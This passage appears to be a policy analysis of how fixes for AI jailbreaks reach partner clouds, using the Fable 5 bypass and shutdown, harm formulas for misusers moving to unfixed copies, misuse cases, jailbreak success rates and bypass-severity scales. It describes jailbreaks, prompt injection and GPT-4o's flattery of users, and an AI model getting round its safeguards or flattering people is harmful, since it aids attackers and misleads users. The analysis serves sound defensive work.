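| From the first release to completion on Anthropic's platform and Google Cloud | 4 to 16 September | 12 |
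| Further wait on Bedrock | 16 to 18 September | 2 |

Bedrock customers waited 44 days for the fix, only two days longer than customers on the other platforms. Most of that time went to finding the fault, partly because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can look at customers' conversations. Anthropic then needed 12 days to install the fix on all the servers it runs itself. Google Cloud finished by the same date, so partner clouds aren't always slower.

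The other two faults were on Anthropic's own servers and did not affect the partner clouds. Both began on 25 August, when Anthropic changed the software for one type of chip it uses. Anthropic undid one change on 2 September and the other in stages, for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. Keeping a partner's servers separate delays fixes, but it can also protect the partner's customers from the developer's mistakes.

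Anthropic and AWS announced the Fable 5 shutdown within hours of the order, while the corrected router took two weeks to get everywhere, largely because the two kinds of work differ. To switch a model off, the host only changes a permission. Installing new serving software is riskier because it can be slow, inaccurate or incompatible with some chips, so a careful host installs it on a few machines and monitors them before continuing.

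### What makes a cloud company act

What happened in June was very different from what AWS normally promises customers. On its page for Fable 5, AWS commits to keeping the model until at least 9 June 2027, with a winding-down period of at least six months. Google Cloud's ordinary withdrawals are also slow. On 8 July 2026 it announced that it would stop serving xAI's Grok 4.1 models on 20 August, giving customers 43 days' notice. It gave three months' notice for 16 endpoints that serve open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3.

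Cloud companies make these promises because their customers need time to test a replacement. A developer that wants a model withdrawn the same day is asking its partner to let those customers down, so its power to insist depends on their contract. Anthropic's contracts with the cloud companies aren't public. AWS's quick response is equally consistent with a binding clause of the kind O'Brien and colleagues recommended and with AWS not wanting to defy the Commerce Department.

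The Fable case is weak evidence of how quickly a partner cloud would act on an ordinary request from Anthropic. The order was addressed to Anthropic, but AWS is also an American company, and it would have taken a serious legal risk by continuing to sell Fable 5 to foreign customers after hearing of the ban. AWS gave the order as the reason in its notice. A request based only on Anthropic's opinion of a flaw might have led to a week of discussion. Amazon was also an unusually well-informed partner, because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and its researchers had reported the bypass.

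The order also removed a commercial problem. If a developer asks three clouds to withdraw a popular model, the first to comply loses customers to the other two, so each has a reason to wait and to question how serious the flaw is. In June no cloud could gain by waiting, because Anthropic was closing its own service and the request had legal force everywhere.

The case also doesn't show when a developer would choose to switch a model off everywhere. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It argued that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Without the order, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept Fable 5 on sale while it trained the new classifier. Even its later plan for the most severe bypasses doesn't commit it to a shutdown.

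Fable 5 was also only three days old. Few companies can have built anything essential on it by then, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Switching off a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be a harder decision for the developer and every host.

Contracts with customers are a second source of power. Before using Fable 5 on Bedrock, a customer has to accept an end-user licence, and AWS can suspend customers who break the developer's usage rules. Anthropic therefore only has to persuade AWS that a prohibited use is happening, not that it is harmful. This helps against a customer who breaks the rules, but not against a flaw that affects everybody, because customers who have kept to the licence have done nothing to justify cutting them off.

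The host's own release process determines how quickly every change except a shutdown reaches customers. At launch, AWS offered Fable 5 on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and gave accounts access gradually, with priority based on how much they already used Bedrock. On the same day, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, offered the model in North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. By 1 July, Classmethod found Fable 5 listed in five Bedrock regions. If AWS installs a new classifier in the same gradual way, a bank in one region could have it days before a bank using the same model in another.

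Customers can find out some of this in advance. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether a supplier could keep sending their requests to a suspended model unless the companies stopped it. A company that reaches Claude through two relays and a cloud account may not know whether this could happen.

A developer could measure how long a shutdown takes by rehearsing one. It could pick an old model that few people use, warn its customers, ask every cloud to switch the model off for an hour, and record when each endpoint stopped answering. The drill would show whether the right people answer the phone on a Friday evening. It would also find forgotten endpoints, such as one in a distant region that keeps working after everyone believes the model is off. It wouldn't measure how long a partner might argue about a real request.

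## What incomplete reach costs

Any fix short of a complete shutdown usually misses some copies, at least for a while. Two simple arguments about how much harm those copies can do lead to opposite conclusions.

### The share argument and the weakest-copy argument

The share argument holds that a partial fix is usually good enough:

1. Most harmful use of a model runs through endpoints that the developer or its partners can change.
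2. A good fix stops nearly all the harmful use on those endpoints.
3. People whom the fix stops don't carry on somewhere else.

If all three premises hold, the fix prevents most of the harm, even if some copies never receive it.

The weakest-copy argument holds that a partial fix achieves little:

1. At least one usable copy lacks the fix.
2. A determined misuser will look for that copy and find it.
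3. That copy will do what the fixed copies refuse to do.

If these hold, the fix hardly changes the risk from determined misusers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, applies the same reasoning to rival companies' models. In the full title of its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI writes that frontier AI "Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

The share argument is about the total amount of harm, while the weakest-copy argument is about whether one particular person can succeed, so both can be right about the same fix. O'Brien and colleagues suggested capping requests to slow the production of misinformation, and filtering outputs to stop the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs. Halving the amount of misinformation probably does some good, but halving the number of people with a working weapon design still leaves some people with one.

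### What happens when misusers move

Count all the harmful use of a model before the fix as 1. Each copy i has a share sᵢ of that use, and after the fix it still serves a fraction fᵢ of its share. If nobody moves, the remaining harm is

R = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of harmful use runs on copies the fix doesn't reach, and that the fix lets through 1% of harmful requests everywhere else. Then the share of harm that remains is R = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, so the fix prevents about 89% of the harm.

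Now suppose that a fraction m of the blocked misusers move to an uncovered copy, which gives them everything they wanted. The remaining harm becomes

R + m(1 − R)

With m = 0.5, this is 0.109 + 0.5 × 0.891 = 0.5545, so the same fix now prevents less than half of the harm. The formula can also be written as m + (1 − m)R, so the harm can't fall below m while an uncovered copy remains within reach. If the developer improved its classifier until nothing leaked through, the total would fall only from 0.5545 to 0.55.

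The next table keeps the 1% leakage and varies the other two numbers.

| Harmful use on uncovered copies | Nobody moves | One in ten moves | Half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

If nobody moves to an uncovered copy, the share of use already on those copies determines nearly all of the total. If half move, raising that share from 1% to 30% adds only 14 points to a total that is already above 50%.

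Adding up harm also hides the danger of a single success. Suppose ten people want the same weapon design and each has a 10.9% chance of getting it. If their chances are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one succeeds, even if nobody switches to a copy the fix doesn't reach. If each blocked person then has a 50% chance of switching and getting the design, the chance of at least one success is above 99.9%.

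### Flaws whose users stay put

People who get bad medical advice from a chatbot usually don't know it is bad, so they have no reason to look for an unrepaired copy when the developer repairs the chatbot. The same is true of most people whom GPT-4o flattered in April 2025, although a few may have missed the flattery after it stopped. For accidental flaws like these, m is close to zero and the share argument is nearly right, so repairing the most popular product first is a good plan.

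People using copies the fix didn't reach still need help, and they won't go looking for it. The developer can do a lot of good just by telling the businesses that serve them what to test for.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the page or email obeys them. The user is the victim and doesn't switch to an unfixed copy, but the attacker can choose whom to target. A fix protects the users of every copy that gets it, and attackers may then concentrate on users of the other copies. They can harm only those users, though, and a company whose agent is vulnerable wants a fix as soon as it hears of one.

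According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. Gray Swan also found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

### Where harmful use takes place

A developer and its partners can reach much more of the use of some models than of others. Anthropic has never published the weights of Fable 5, so unless somebody steals them, nearly every copy runs on servers that Anthropic or a partner cloud controls. The gaps are mostly delays, such as when a cloud hasn't yet installed a new classifier. People can run any number of copies of an open model such as Gemma where Google can't see them.

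The totals that companies publish aren't enough to work out how large that unseen part is. OpenAI counts ChatGPT's weekly users and Google counts variants of Gemma, but neither count measures a share of requests. The share argument also depends on *harmful* use, which may be distributed quite differently from ordinary use.

Many criminals use the developer's own services. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers wrote advertisements with ChatGPT and used OpenAI's API to automate conversations with victims. They apparently had no need for an obscure copy of the model, because most of their requests were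 for ordinary help with advertising, translation and bookkeeping.

These cases don't show what proportion of misuse happens on OpenAI's services, because OpenAI sees only its own customers. A gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record with any developer.

### Whether blocked misusers move

The clearest example of people misusing more than one company's model is an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same people. OpenAI calls this a striking illustration of how such groups "can hop between models".

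But the order of events doesn't prove that the ban caused the move. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) treats the overlap as a sign that the group was using both companies' tools, and the group may have been doing so before OpenAI acted.

Another group asked ChatGPT for help with phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords) and looked into automating the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI hadn't banned the group yet, and it couldn't confirm whether the group built the system or which model it used. This is evidence that misusers know about other models, but it is little help in estimating how many switch after being blocked.

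In a case from February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described the use of locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones, across the wider effort.

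The refusal doesn't seem to have stopped the campaign, but another model may not have written the plan, because the campaign employed at least hundreds of people who could have written it themselves. The user also kept using ChatGPT for the paperwork, so someone whose misuse is blocked can remain a customer.

None of this gives a value for m. Companies know only about the misusers they catch. Those who give up after a refusal leave no further trace, and those who move are identified as having moved only if another company catches them and somebody connects the two cases. Large organised groups are also more likely to appear in these reports than a lone fraudster who tries once and loses interest. Still, m seems to be well above zero for organised groups and is probably much lower for casual misusers.

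Suspending accounts does little against a misuser who plans to abandon them, so that person may not need to leave the service at all. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each one for a single conversation to make a small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account.

Repeated attempts also make it easier to get past classifiers and refusals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 69% chance against Neon. The 1% leakage in the worked example is therefore too low for an attacker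 who keeps trying.

### When another model does the same job

Fixing every copy of a model doesn't remove the same ability from other models. Anthropic made this argument when it called the June bypass of Fable 5 minor because weaker models could do the same task.

One of those models, Kimi K2.7, has public weights. Even if Anthropic had fixed every copy of Fable 5 and persuaded OpenAI to fix GPT-5.5, an attacker could still have downloaded Kimi.

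To include this in the formula, suppose the same half of blocked misusers would turn to a different model if they couldn't find an uncovered copy. Let q be how well that model does the job, from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as good). If every copy is fixed and there is no leakage, the remaining harm is m × q.

| Quality of the best other model (q) | Harm left with partial reach | Harm left with full reach | Gain from full reach |
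|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Getting a fix to the last copies prevents more than half of the original harm if no other model can help the attacker, and almost none of it if another model is just as good.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, since it was defending a product that the government had forced off the market. It compared the models on the handful of vulnerabilities in one report, and its announcement doesn't explain how much help the weaker models got. Finding a flaw is much easier in a short piece of code already known to be faulty than among millions of lines. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor but admitted to knowing very little about the specifics. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security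 think tank CNAS, makes the bypass sound more serious, describing reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the safeguards and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks.

The objection also becomes dangerous if every developer relies on it, because each could decline to fix a flaw on the grounds that its rivals' models have the same one, and nobody would fix it. O'Brien and colleagues expected that if a severe incident was likely to recur in other companies' models, outside parties might need to be involved in the repair.

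FAR.AI's tests suggest that such cooperation would involve a lot of work. Its researchers combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

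FAR.AI concludes that an attacker whom one model refuses "can simply move to the next one". It measured how cheaply attackers could move, but not how many do. A cheap jailbreak of a weaker model also doesn't help an attacker who needs something only the stronger model can do.

### Rating the severity of a bypass

Whoever decides how far a fix must reach therefore needs to know how much the bypass adds to what attackers already have. Two proposed scales start from that question. Anthropic published a draft of one in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had released the other, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, by early November. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members.

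The Forum's version gives a bypass four scores from zero to three, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains.

| Score | Zero means | Three means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
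| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score limits the other three. If a bypass only helps someone knock a website offline, which criminals already sell as a service, it rates low however easy it is to use. The Forum says a flaw that scores zero can still do harm, but ordinary security practices should deal with it.

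Anthropic's draft uses similar measures and stops scoring if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise it adds up the scores to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times worse than the last. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon.

Both scales compare a bypass with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

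The scales are still drafts. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its version before then. Scoring the June bypass on these scales would not have settled the argument either. According to Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero, and anyone who doubted that evidence would also have doubted a score based on it.

### Which flaws need full reach

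Neither scale measures how many copies a fix can reach, although Anthropic's rule about slow repairs comes close. A developer can still use the four scores to decide how hard to press the hosts of copies the fix has not reached.

Capability gain matters most. A gain of three on Fable 5 would give an attacker roughly what Mythos 5 gives its approved partners. Because no weaker model could provide that, the developer would need the fix on every cloud and would have a good case for switching the model off wherever the fix was late. If the gain is zero, fixing the last few copies is a low priority.

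The scope of a bypass affects how many people would bother to move to an uncovered copy. A bypass for one narrow task attracts the few who need that task, but a universal one is worth learning for anyone with bad intentions. Ease of use matters too, since most casual misusers can't use a bypass that needs expert steering, even on an uncovered copy.

The easier a bypass is to discover, the less time the developer can safely wait to fix it. If only a trusted researcher knows about it, a partner cloud can take two weeks to install a classifier without much danger, but if it is on social media, attackers will try it on every cloud the same evening. The fix can also reveal the bypass. Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build exploits by studying a security patch, and someone who sees one cloud start refusing a request that another still answers gets a similar clue. A developer should therefore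 try to release a fix for a secret, serious bypass on all its hosts at once, even if that means briefly delaying it on its own service.

| Flaw | Do affected users move? | Reach worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or bad advice | Hardly ever | The largest products first, then warnings to businesses |
| Prompt injection | No, but attackers can choose their targets | Every operator willing to install the fix |
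| Bypass that adds nothing to existing tools | Some do, and gain little | Ordinary updates |
| Serious bypass that few people know | Few can | Every host, preferably at the same time |
| Serious bypass that anyone can find and use | Many will | Every copy at once, or a shutdown |

The last row is out of reach for open weights. The scales also work strangely there, because raters compare against existing tools, and a public model becomes one of them. Once people can download a model that designs dangerous malware, a bypass that gets the same malware out of a closed model adds nothing and scores zero, although the danger is greater than before. A low score then means only that fixing the closed model would prevent little harm.
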